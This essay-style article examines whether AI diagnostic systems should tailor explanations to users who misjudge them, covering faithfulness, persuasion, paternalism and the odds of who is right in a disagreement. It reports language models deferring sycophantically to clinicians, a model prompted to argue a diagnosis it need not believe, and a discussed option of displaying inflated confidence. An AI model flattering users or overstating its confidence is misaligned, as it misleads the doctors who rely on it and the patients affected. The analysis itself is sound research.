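# Whether to adjust AI explanations when users misjudge the system, and how to decide in each case

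## What it means to adjust an explanation against a user's judgement

AI systems that advise people often give reasons for their advice. A program that suggests a diagnosis, for example, may list the symptoms that counted most or add a few sentences of justification. These reasons are called machine explanations, and the field that studies them is explainable AI. Users sometimes dismiss correct advice or follow wrong advice. One proposed remedy is adjustment, which means changing an explanation or its presentation based on information the system has or infers about the user's judgement. The diagnosis program would be adjusting its explanation if it gave a different text to a doctor who had just disagreed with it, but not if it gave every user a shorter text.

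Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, ran experiments in which doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions with the help of an AI assistant. One example patient is a seven-year-old boy with a fever, a recent cold, a hoarse voice and mild pain in the right tonsil, under the jaw and in the windpipe. A doctor might diagnose viral pharyngitis, a viral sore throat, while the system proposes acute laryngitis, an inflammation of the voice box. The doctor thinks the tonsil pain makes laryngitis less likely and is inclined to ignore the advice. The system could add nothing, or it could respond with a paragraph supporting laryngitis, explaining that hoarseness is a hallmark of the condition and that a recent cold fits too. Laryngitis was the right answer, though the doctor would not know that yet.

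The language model GPT-4o wrote that paragraph. The researchers told it to make a convincing case for the proposed diagnosis "even if you don't believe" it. A supporting explanation like this one gives reasons to think the advice is correct. They also had the model write a counter-explanation, which gives reasons why the advice may be wrong. Both texts use the same symptoms. In the supporting explanation, the changed voice is a hallmark of laryngitis and the tonsil pain fits the inflammation. In the counter-explanation, the voice is not hoarse enough and the tonsil pain suggests pharyngitis. A designer with both texts could nudge the doctor toward or away from the diagnosis, and either text would look like ordinary medical reasoning.

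### Kinds of explanation, and faithfulness

Explanations take other forms besides written rationales like these. Many systems show feature weights, numbers for how much each input counted towards the output. LIME, a well-known method that *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes, gets these weights by altering the input many times, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results near the original case. Hoarseness might then have a large positive weight for laryngitis and tonsil pain a small negative one. For images, salience maps highlight the regions that most affected the output. Other systems explain by example, showing similar past cases or a counterfactual, which is a version of the case altered just enough to change the output (the same boy with a normal voice, say). Displayed confidence is a more limited explanation,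 since "80% sure" gives no reason, but it also affects how people take the advice, and a designer can adjust it too.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the system's output. If a diagnostic model had learned to rely on which clinic sent the record, a faithful explanation would show that, even though it is a poor basis for a diagnosis. One fairly direct way to check this for LIME is to run its weighted sum on new inputs near the case and see how often it agrees with the full system.

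A perfectly faithful explanation of a neural network is possible in principle, but it would be too long to use. As Gilpin and colleagues point out, it could list every operation and parameter in the network. ResNet, a popular image classifier, performs about ten billion operations on a single picture. Any explanation a person can use leaves out nearly all of this, so faithfulness is a matter of degree and somebody has to decide what to omit.

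The check is much harder with written rationales. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) expected language models to pick up the habits of human explainers, who select a few causes and add illustrations. A person explaining 12 divided by 4 may talk about sharing slices of pizza without having thought of pizza while doing the calculation. Three raters read 200 answers by GPT-4 and found explanations in 137. By majority vote, 86 of these contained illustrative elements, 79 listed contributing factors, and none was misleading. That last result is reassuring about the content of the explanations, but the raters could not see what went on inside the model. Kunz and Kuhlmann also cite experiments in which superficial cues in a prompt changed a model's answers, but its explanations never mentioned the cues.

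The laryngitis paragraph is an extreme case because there was no medical reasoning behind the advice for it to be faithful to. The assistant in the controlled experiments was simulated by a program that drew a confidence level at random and then picked the right diagnosis with a probability tied to that level. The paragraph could still be sound medicine and help a doctor who read it. One reason arguments about adjustment get confused is that an explanation can be useful to the user and give them no information about the system.

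*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should assess an explanation's faithfulness first, because an unfaithful one may lead users to reject a system or to trust it without good reason. They also point out that SHAP, another method for computing feature weights, rests on different assumptions from LIME, so the two can give different weights for the same output even when both are faithful. A designer who insists on faithfulness can therefore still choose what to show, and could do so with the user's opinion in mind.

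### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the data scientist Bernease Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), which distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows. It can still be short, since the format might be a decision tree of fewer than ten levels. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that faithfulness to be easier to follow or more convincing, and is often adapted to the user's preferences, knowledge or habits of thought.

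Herman uses "persuasive" more broadly than its accusatory tone suggests. She counts it as persuasive when a developer builds a tree of forty levels and then cuts it to ten so that people can read it. The boundary looks a little soft here, because much the same ten-level tree would count as descriptive if the developer had set that limit at the start. The distinction is useful because it makes people say how much faithfulness they gave up, and for whose benefit. It also leads to a question that Herman asks but leaves open: "When is it unethical to manipulate an explanation to better persuade users?"

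Gilpin and colleagues hold that it is unethical to simplify an explanation to raise trust when users cannot understand the limits of the simplified description, and worse if the designer has tuned the explanation to hide the system's faults. This covers the crude cases, but it doesn't settle what to do about the doctor and the boy, where the extra paragraph hides no known fault and might well correct a mistake. Deciding those cases requires some account of what manipulation is.

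Herman was mainly worried about something less deliberate. People tend to understand and trust models that match what they already expect. If researchers score explanations by how users respond to them, then beyond some point an explanation earns a better score by resembling the user's mistaken picture of the model, even as it becomes less faithful. Nobody has to intend this. One remedy she considers is to write the user's influence into the objective openly, where a designer can see it and control it. Her example is "user conviction", the tendency of a person to trust their own judgement over the explanation, which she represents as a number C_user between 0 and 1. The term is

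$$C_{user}\sum_i \left(y_{user}(x_i)-\hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\right)^2$$

where x_i is a case, y_user is the output the user expects for it, and ŷ_expl is the output that the explanation predicts. (Explanations in her sense are small models, so one can run them and get predictions.) The sum is large when the explanation contradicts the user and zero when it agrees with them on every case.

Now add this term to a loss, a quantity that the computer makes as small as possible when it builds the explanation. Let the rest of the loss be the ordinary measure of unfaithfulness, the squared gap between the explanation's prediction and the model's real output, f. For a single case, writing u for the user's expectation, e for the explanation's prediction and C for C_user, the total is

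$$(f-e)^2 + C(u-e)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives the minimum:

$$e=\frac{f+Cu}{1+C}$$

The result is a weighted average of the model's output and the user's belief. Suppose the model gives laryngitis a probability of 0.80, the doctor expects 0.30, and C is 0.25. The best explanation under this loss puts the model's output at 0.70. If C rises to 1, that figure drops to 0.55, halfway to the doctor's view. (This assumes the explanation can take any value; a small tree would be less flexible.) The most stubborn users get the least faithful explanations. Herman doesn't recommend flattering users this way, but writes the term down because the same pull may already exist, unmeasured, wherever user ratings decide which explanations are kept.

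### Flattering a judgement and counteracting it

The formula shifts the explanation towards what the user already thinks, which flatters the user's judgement even if the tone isn't flattering. An adjustment can also counteract the judgement, as when the doctor who leans towards pharyngitis gets extra reasons for laryngitis. Srinivasan and Thomason propose an adjustment of this second kind, which gives reasons when trust is low and counter-reasons when it is high.

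Counteracting a user's judgement is no safer for faithfulness. With the same numbers, subtracting the conviction term instead of adding it gives an explanation of about 0.97, which overstates the model's output of 0.80 to push against the doctor's judgement. An explanation can counteract a judgement without this distortion, for example by showing a true reason that the doctor seems to have missed, but the adjustment then consists of choosing which reason to show.

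There is good evidence that current systems tend to flatter users without being told to, although the best of it concerns the advice itself and not just the explanation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's opinion attached. The models were instructed to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the true one, the models' own lists included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. When the clinician's list contained it, the models' lists included it more often, by 20.4 points, perhaps partly because the models were copying.

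Lopez and colleagues then had simulated clinicians argue with the models. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one in 97% of runs and a wrong diagnosis for the correct one in 100%, so it agreed with the clinician almost regardless of who was right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 accepted a true correction in only about 27% of runs and a false one in 6 to 7%. A model that rejects false corrections may therefore reject most true ones too, and a designer who wants true corrections to be accepted needs some way of telling good arguments from bad.

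### Acceptance, rejection and error

Whether an adjustment helps depends on who was right. Reliance means acting on the system's advice, and it is appropriate when the user accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Imagine a doctor whose first diagnosis differs from the system's in 40 cases. The system is right in 30 of them and wrong in 10, and the doctor decides as follows (the counts are invented):

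| | Doctor accepts the advice | Doctor rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 21 (appropriate reliance) | 9 (under-reliance) | 30 |
| System wrong | 4 (over-reliance) | 6 (appropriate reliance) | 10 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the doctor accepts, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that the doctor rejects, here 9 out of 30, or 30%. An explanation that makes all the advice more convincing should lower the under-reliance rate and raise the over-reliance rate. Rejecting wrong advice does not make the doctor right, because with four possible diagnoses the doctor and the system can both be wrong.

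Srinivasan and Thomason define the rates this way and count only cases where the user and the system initially disagree. If the doctor had already chosen laryngitis, "accepting" the system's laryngitis would not be evidence of the system's influence. But of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten scored final decisions without checking whether the user had changed their mind, and ten tracked the change.

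The denominators also vary. One pair of formulas that Raees and Papangelis list divides both kinds of error by all initial disagreements. On the invented counts, over-reliance is then 4 out of 40, or 10% (provided the doctor's first answer was right in those four cases), and under-reliance is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%. The same doctor now seems to have a bigger problem with under-reliance than with over-reliance. With row totals as denominators, the over-reliance rate doesn't fall merely because the system makes fewer mistakes, so they are better for judging an adjustment.

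Real studies don't always report enough to fill in the table. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear doctors, from junior residents to professors, read 100 images alone and then again three months later with a system's answers beside them. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the system's. The doctors adopted the system's answer in 395 of these, and it was right in 379 and wrong in 16. They rejected it in the other 104 and ended up right in 33. In the remaining 71 the doctor was wrong, but the study doesn't report whether the system was right.

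The system misread only 5 of the 100 images, however, so it can have been wrong in at most 65 readings. This puts over-reliance between about 25% and 33%, and under-reliance between about 13% and 16%. The doctors saw no explanation or confidence figure, so these rates roughly reflect the effect of advice alone. They are not exact because some doctors changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the system. In 33 readings, doctors changed a correct first diagnosis to a wrong one even though the system had agreed with the first.

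None of these numbers measures trust, which is an attitude, the belief that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it by asking people. Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a trust rating from 0 to 10 after every case, and the ratings were related to behaviour. Doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But trust and behaviour don't always match. As Raees and Papangelis note, a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice, and another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

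## Arguments for adjusting explanations and for leaving them alone

A hospital whose doctors keep rejecting an AI system's correct advice could leave the system's explanations faithful and offer more detail to anyone who wants it. It could have the system add reasons whenever a doctor seems about to make a mistake, or even overstate its confidence. It could also have the system stop making recommendations and supply evidence about whatever diagnosis the doctor is considering. Each option has defenders, though some of them were writing about other subjects. The arguments for correcting people come mostly from philosophy and law, and those for deceiving them from interface design.

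### Putting faithfulness first

Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by two standards. It is interpretable if people can understand it, and it is more complete if it lets them anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Completeness in this sense is close to faithfulness. The two standards conflict, so Gilpin and colleagues want systems to offer both simple and detailed descriptions rather than a single compromise, and they want researchers to assess an explanation method across that whole range.

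The doctor with the hoarse seven-year-old might then see the three symptoms with the largest weights and a figure for how often this short summary matches the model on similar patients, and could open the full list. The explanation would stay the same even if the doctor had doubts. The policy is most useful when the system is at fault. If the model relied on the clinic instead of the symptoms, the full list would show this, while a well-written paragraph about hoarseness would hide it.

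Doctors would have to look at the detail, though. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reviews experiments in which most participants did not engage with explanations. Those who did tended to become overconfident, in one study even when the explanation contained no useful information. Miller points out that most participants in this kind of research are members of the public with little at stake. Doctors may be more attentive, but he also reports a study in which many expert board-game players ignored an AI assistant's explanations.

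The usefulness of a faithful explanation also depends on what the doctor is trying to find out. Miller separates two judgements a doctor makes at once, one about the patient's illness and one about whether the tool's reasoning is sound. A faithful explanation helps mainly with the second. For the simulated assistant in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, it would have described a weighted lottery. A doctor would want to know that, but would learn nothing from it about the boy's throat.

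### Correcting the user

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend libertarian paternalism, the view that governments and employers may arrange choices to steer people towards what is better for them, as long as it stays easy to choose otherwise. For example, a pension plan can enrol employees automatically and let them leave. The paragraph in favour of laryngitis is consistent with this view, because the doctor can read it and still enter pharyngitis.

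Epistemic paternalism applies a similar idea to beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991, using the example of American judges, who may keep relevant evidence from a jury if it is likely to mislead jurors much more than it informs them. Under Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 definition, a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's inquiry, without consulting that person about the interference, in order to improve what the person believes or knows. A system that detected the doctor's doubt and picked its reasons accordingly would arguably meet all three conditions, unless someone had consulted the doctor beforehand.

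Adjusting explanations can reduce mistakes, but whether it does depends on how often the system is right when people doubt it. In the invented table above, the advice was right in 9 of the 15 cases where the doctor rejected it. Suppose a persuasive paragraph reversed a third of these rejections, whether the advice was right or wrong. The doctor would accept three more correct diagnoses and two more wrong ones, a small gain. If the system had been wrong in most of the rejected cases, the same paragraph could have done more harm than good.

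Anyone who corrects people in this way therefore needs to know a good deal. *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* argues that a justified epistemic paternalist must be in an unusually strong position to know, and that most would-be paternalists are not. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, which deals with false beliefs about Covid-19, adds that the institutions powerful enough to control information widely, such as governments and social media companies, seem the least suited to doing it. A company that sells diagnostic software is in a similar position on a smaller scale. It has better data than any single doctor on how the software performs, but it has a commercial interest in doctors accepting its advice.

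A moral objection also applies, even if the corrections are accurate. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell traces Thaler and Sunstein's view to the assumption that paternalism is bad because it coerces people, which would make gentle steering fairly innocent. He rejects this assumption because a more coercive measure can be less objectionable. For example, requiring every doctor to get a second opinion is more restrictive than showing a paragraph to one doctor whom the software has marked as unreliable, but most doctors would probably find the requirement less insulting.

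In an example from LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina steers Ursula towards the college that Tina thinks is better for her. Tina may well be right, but Ursula still has some reason to resent the steering, because it makes the choice less fully her own.

The doctor's position differs somewhat from Ursula's. Ursula is choosing her own education and bears most of the consequences of a mistake, whereas the doctor is choosing a treatment for a child. Paternalism ordinarily means interfering with people for their own good, so much of the objection doesn't apply when the interference is for the patient's good. One can still object that the system doesn't respect the doctor's ability to reason, even when every reason it offers is good.

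### Deceiving the user for the user's good

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) define benevolent deception as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers have focused so much on eliminating malicious deception that they have ignored the useful kind. The press has covered two of Adar's examples. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes a telephone exchange that, when it misrouted a call, connected the caller to a wrong number instead of reporting an error. Vice's *If my smartphone was really that smart, it would lie to me* describes a therapy robot that under-reports how much patients have moved, to encourage them to move more.

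In diagnosis, the idea could allow a system to show 97% confidence in laryngitis when the model's actual confidence was 80%, if the higher number led more doctors to accept correct advice.

The comparison with the robot is weak, however. The robot's designer knows the patient should move more, up to some safe limit, and a false reading always pushes the patient that way. In diagnosis, more trust is not always better, because a system that inflated its confidence would do so for its wrong diagnoses too. Doctors could also no longer tell an 80% case from a 97% one, which they need to do to decide when to overrule the system.

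Deception also obscures who is responsible. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Responsibility and the illusion of control* (2015) describes a hypothetical accident that people blame on someone who pressed the wrong button, when the designers had deliberately misled users about what the controls did. It raises the question of whether those designers would come forward. A doctor who treated the boy because of a false 97% would have to answer for the decision without knowing what had gone wrong.

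The philosopher Colin Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, distinguishes considerations that remove the disrespect in an act, as informed consent can, from those that merely outweigh it, as good consequences do. Someone who lies for a good end may therefore still owe an apology, and the victim may reasonably feel resentment. This seems right about the doctor. In practice, doctors who learned of the false figures would also have reason to discount the true ones.

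Benevolent deception is easiest to defend when the designer knows the right outcome in advance and the user would probably approve on finding out. A therapy patient might well laugh about the robot, but a doctor is unlikely to react that way to the confidence display.

### Giving evidence and leaving the verdict to the user

Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system stops arguing for its own answer. He describes two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. Miller thinks current explainable AI mostly copies Bluster. He considers even an explanation of why the system chose laryngitis instead of pharyngitis to be persuasion, because it contains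 only evidence for the recommendation and against the alternative.

His worked example is the diagnosis of skin lesions, with seven possible conditions. The system highlights three as likely, without ranking them, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour. It lists the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against.

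The hoarse boy's doctor would ask about pharyngitis, see the tonsil pain listed as evidence for it and the hoarse voice as evidence against it, and could then ask about laryngitis. The doctor's question determines what appears on the screen, rather than a guess about how much the doctor trusts the system.

Miller bases the design on how experts appear to think, which is to form a hypothesis quickly and then test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on an early idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

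Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach on people. They used a measure called weight of evidence, which compares how likely a piece of evidence e is if a hypothesis h is true with how likely it is if h is false:

$$w(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that 80% of children with laryngitis are hoarse, compared with 20% of similar children without it. Hoarseness then multiplies the odds of laryngitis by four. If 20% of those with laryngitis have tonsil pain, against 40% of those without, tonsil pain halves the odds. A doctor who starts at even odds and takes both facts into account should end at two to one, or about 67%. (This assumes that the symptoms are independent once the diagnosis is fixed.)

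In these experiments, people made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for and against hypotheses than when they saw a recommendation or an explanation alone, and they relied less on the system. However, under-reliance was slightly higher than with recommendations. Under-reliance is the doubting doctor's mistake, so evaluative AI may help that doctor least. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the approach to medicine with a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

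Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than reading an answer. When he asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three out of more than 100 chose Bluster. But in experiments he cites, the designs that made people think before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance slightly and were the least popular with participants, so people may like the idea of Prudence more than the work involved. He recommends evaluative AI for fairly important decisions that a person has time to explore and must answer for, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale.

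### Whether any explanation can be neutral

Defenders of correction argue against leaving explanations alone. They say that every usable explanation is already a selection, so designers might as well select whatever leads to the right decision. Thaler and Sunstein make a similar argument about cafeterias, which have to put some food first and might as well put the healthy food there.

The premise is true of people as well as machines. *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering* reports Fabien Medvecky's observation that everyday testimony seems to fit the definition of epistemic paternalism. When asked for the time, for example, people round it to the nearest minute or more without asking permission, because they assume that is all the other person needs.

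Nobody objects to selecting what an explanation includes, but that doesn't make every reason for selecting equally good. At nine minutes past three, one person might say "ten past" for convenience, and another might say "quarter past" to make a friend hurry. Both are inexact, but only the second person is trying to influence what the friend does.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, draw this line using the philosopher Claudia Mills's example of a politician. In a conservative working-class area, he talks about jobs and leaves out his support for gay rights. He mentions that support to a gay and lesbian group but leaves out his planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because no politician can cover every policy at every event. Mitchell and Douglas agree that he could properly choose the topics his listeners care about most. They object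 that he chose topics that would win votes and avoided others the same listeners may have cared about just as much. This leaves them with a false idea of what he has to say on those subjects.

Selecting which evidence to mention can greatly change a user's conclusion even when every statement is true. With the made-up figures above, a doctor who starts at even odds should put the probability of laryngitis at 80% after hearing only about the hoarseness, 33% after hearing only about the tonsil pain, and 67% after hearing about both.

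A designer can check which sort of selection a system is making by changing the recommendation while keeping the patient the same. The symptoms that help distinguish laryngitis from pharyngitis don't depend on which one the system recommends. But in Srinivasan and Thomason's pair of texts, the desired verdict determined whether the boy's voice counted for or against laryngitis.

Which symptoms are relevant to mention depends on what the doctor has missed. One doctor may have overlooked the hoarseness and another the tonsil pain. A system that pointed out whichever symptom the doctor had overlooked would be selecting for relevance, even though each message would push the doctor in one direction. If it mentioned an overlooked symptom only when that symptom favoured its own advice, it would be selecting for a verdict.

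Showing everything relevant would not remove all influence either. *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* (2024), a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, describes a hypothetical person who hears scientific arguments for two opposed diets and can't judge which are stronger, so the choice may depend on who spoke first. Evaluative AI also has to put one list above the other, and in Miller's example it has already made four of the seven conditions less prominent. So the claim that no explanation is neutral still holds, but it doesn't support choosing facts by the verdict they produce.

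### Whether offering good reasons can be paternalistic

George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that rational persuasion, or changing someone's mind by giving her good reasons, can be paternalistic when the persuader acts out of distrust in her capacity to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on her own good. Even when the reasons are excellent, offering them can insult her and intrude on her deliberation.

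Mitchell and Douglas develop the point with the case of Bertha, who has just discovered an unplanned pregnancy and has time to decide what to do. Alice, an acquaintance, arrives uninvited with strong arguments for one of the options. This is too early, because Bertha hasn't yet had the chance to think about it herself, and a firm opinion from someone else makes that harder. They borrow Tsai's comparison to a philosophy teacher who holds back an opinion at first so that students can consider the idea for themselves. Persuasion can also come too late, because once Bertha has committed herself, it implies that she decided badly. A close friend could properly say things that Alice can't, and a tentative suggestion would be easier to accept than a forceful one.

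The laryngitis paragraph meets these conditions fairly well. In the example, the doctor has already formed a view when the system responds but has not yet treated the boy. Hospitals provide such systems to give advice, so the system's role is closer to a colleague's than to an intrusive acquaintance's.

The motive is harder to assess. It would have to belong to the people who write the software's rules, because software has no motives in the relevant sense. Srinivasan and Thomason's rule adds reasons when the user's trust in the system is low, but a doctor can have low trust without reasoning badly. A rule that identified certain doctors as poor diagnosticians and gave them more forceful arguments would come much closer to what Tsai describes.

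Philosophers who take up Tsai's argument disagree about why rational persuasion can be wrong, and this affects what a designer should do. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that rational persuasion is sometimes disrespectful but holds that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, a doctor who has asked the system to challenge doubtful diagnoses has little reason to object when it does. Stevens and Casey, in *Asking before Arguing?*, explain that asking first might matter even when the argument is good, because once people understand a reason, they have little direct control over how it affects their beliefs. A doctor who has read that hoarseness is a hallmark of laryngitis can't simply decide not to be influenced by that information.

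Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic. Tsai's cases would then involve the same kind of paternalism as Goldman's courtroom example, where the question is whether the gain in knowledge justifies the interference.

Keeping quiet can also be disrespectful. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) treats persuading people as an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. He defends a duty, which other considerations can outweigh, not to give up on persuading people because we distrust them. Galley is writing about moral disagreement, but the point also applies to AI explanations. A system that stopped offering reasons to a doctor who usually rejected them would be treating that doctor as beyond persuasion, which seems at least as insulting as giving an unwanted explanation. Tsai's argument gives designers grounds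 to be careful about when and why they offer reasons, but it doesn't show that silence is safer.

### Which disagreements are factual and which are moral

Much of the dispute over the doubting doctor rests on questions that experiments can answer, at least for a particular system and group of users. Offering fuller explanations works only if doctors open them and can use what they find. Correction works only if the system tends to be right in the cases where doctors doubt it, and if somebody can know this in time. The case for evaluative AI depends partly on whether its gains in accuracy hold up among busy professionals and whether the extra under-reliance stays small.

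The moral disagreements are those that would remain even if the evidence favoured correction. Suppose the system is right in 95% of its disagreements with doctors, and a one-sided paragraph makes the doctors more accurate without saying anything false about the patient. An epistemic paternalist would probably approve of the paragraph. Gilpin and colleagues would still object if it raised trust by describing the system in a way whose limits doctors couldn't understand. Miller recommends evaluative AI largely because he expects it to lead to better decisions, so on that ground he would have to accept the paragraph. But he also designs for users' control over which options to explore, and the paragraph doesn't support that control.

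Suppose that a false confidence figure would improve diagnostic accuracy a little further. A defender of benevolent deception has a reason to use it, while someone who thinks doctors are entitled to the truth about their tools will refuse, even though a few more patients would get the wrong diagnosis. No experiment can settle that disagreement, because it depends on how to weigh a doctor's claim to honest information against a patient's strong claim to the right treatment.

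The conflict is rarely that sharp in practice, because an honest explanation can usually include both the hoarse voice and the tonsil pain. A figure like 95% is also usually unavailable for the cases where doctor and system disagree. The system's overall accuracy is a poor substitute, since those cases may well be the hardest ones.

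## Working out whether the user or the machine is more likely to be right

When a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A designer can estimate how likely the system is to be right when they disagree from how accurate each is alone. That likelihood can be far below the system's overall accuracy.

### The odds in a disagreement

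Take a question with two possible answers. Let *a* be the probability that the system is right and *h* the probability that the user is right. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one tells you nothing about the other. They disagree when the system is right and the user wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *h*), or when the user is right and the system wrong, which has probability *h*(1 − *a*). The system's share of the total is

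$$P(\text{system right}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+h(1-a)}$$

In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's tasks, lay people answered school science questions with two options each. They were right 67% of the time on their own, and the system was right 71% of the time. If their errors are independent, only the system should be right on 23.4% of questions (0.71 × 0.33), and only the user on 19.4% (0.67 × 0.29). They should therefore disagree on about 43% of questions, and the system should be right in about 55% of those disagreements. When the user and the system are equally accurate, each should be right in half of their disagreements, even if both are right 99% of the time overall.

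The system also displayed a confidence between 50% and 95% with each answer. If we use that figure for *a* instead of the average, the system should be right in about 90% of disagreements when its confidence is 95%, and in about 38% when it is 55%.

The doctors' task had four options, so both parties could be wrong in different ways. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own. The simulated system picked its wrong answers at random from the three wrong diagnoses, so when both parties erred they should have chosen different diagnoses two times in three. The three kinds of disagreement then have probabilities of 0.71 × 0.26 = 0.185 (system right), 0.74 × 0.29 = 0.215 (doctor right) and 0.29 × 0.26 × 2/3 = 0.050 (neither). As shares of all disagreements:

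| Task and system's confidence | System right | User right | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, average (71%) | 55% | 45% | – |
| Science questions, 95% | 90% | 10% | – |
| Science questions, 55% | 38% | 62% | – |
| Diagnosis, average (71%) | 41% | 48% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, 95% | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Diagnosis, 55% | 26% | 60% | 14% |

On average, a doctor who ignored the system in every disagreement would do slightly better than one who always followed it. The system is more likely to be right than the doctor once its confidence passes 74%, but it is more likely to be right than wrong only above about 78%. Srinivasan and Thomason's rule adds supporting reasons whenever the user's trust is below 5 out of 10, regardless of the system's confidence, so it would add them even at 55%.

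Giving reasons for the system's advice could still help when the system is probably wrong in the cases where users reject it, because people may be able to tell a sound argument from a weak one. Suppose an explanation persuades a share *p* of the users who would otherwise have rejected right advice, and a share *q* of those who would otherwise have rejected wrong advice. If the system is right in a fraction *s* of the rejected cases, the explanation makes two-option decisions more accurate when *sp* is greater than (1 − *s*)*q*. With *s* at 38%, the explanation would have to be more than 1.6 times as persuasive for right advice as for wrong advice.

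The fraction *s* covers only the disagreements in which the user rejected the advice. If users already accept good advice more often than bad, as in the invented table at the start, *s* is lower than the share of all disagreements in which the system is right.

### Shared errors, poor calibration and private information

In these experiments, the system's errors were independent of people's because a random draw decided whether the system was right. But real systems and people tend to fail on the same cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, strongly in forecasting and more modestly in tasks based on survey experiments. It also tested prompts meant to make the models err differently from people, for example by reasoning in a contrarian way. The correlation turned negative in only one of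 12 combinations of prompt and task.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared an AI model with committees of three people on a set of AI safety questions. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.41 (zero would mean the errors were unrelated). If the lay users' errors on the science questions had been this closely correlated with the system's, the two would have disagreed on about 25% of questions instead of 43%, and the system would have been right in about 58% of those disagreements instead of 55%. Shared errors therefore make disagreement rarer and make the more accurate party slightly more likely to be right when the two disagree. They also make it more common for both to give the same wrong answer, which a rule triggered by disagreement will never catch.

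The average can hide large differences between kinds of question. In the same comparison, people corrected the model relatively often on deceptive alignment (AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals), while the model did much better than people on bias and fairness. Choosing whichever of the two was right on each question would have given an accuracy of 78 to 79%. A designer who used only the two overall accuracies would choose the model's answer on every question, including those where people were more likely to be right.

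Poor calibration is a more obvious problem. A system is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried an overconfident assistant. When it displayed 95% confidence, its real chance of being right averaged 80%. At that level, it would be right in about 66% of its disagreements with lay users, rather than the 90% implied by the displayed confidence. Its overall accuracy was 64%, slightly below that of lay users. It would have been right in about 47% of all its disagreements with them, so it was fairly reasonable for a lay user to ignore it.

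The user may also know something that the system doesn't. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years. Suppose that half the doctors using a system have examined the patient and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have only read the notes and are right 58% of the time. The doctors' average accuracy is 74%. The system, which has only the notes, is right 80% of the time. A rule based on these averages would always side with the system and be right 80% of the time. Siding with the doctors who had examined the patient, and with the system otherwise, would raise this to 85%.

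The system can't make that distinction from the notes. Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this point for rules that assign each case to either the person or the model. If the person relies on information the system cannot observe, even the best rule available to the system will usually fall short of the ideal one. Asking the person a question such as "Have you examined the child?" is a partial remedy, and may help more than further statistical modelling.

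When outcomes are known, a designer can avoid most of these assumptions by counting how often the system was right when it and the user disagreed. In the study of ear images, the published figures imply that the system was right in 434 to 450 of the 499 disagreements (87 to 90%). That would be a good reason to help those doctors take the system's advice more seriously on similar images, but it is weak evidence about other doctors or other diseases.

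### Estimating who is right in each case

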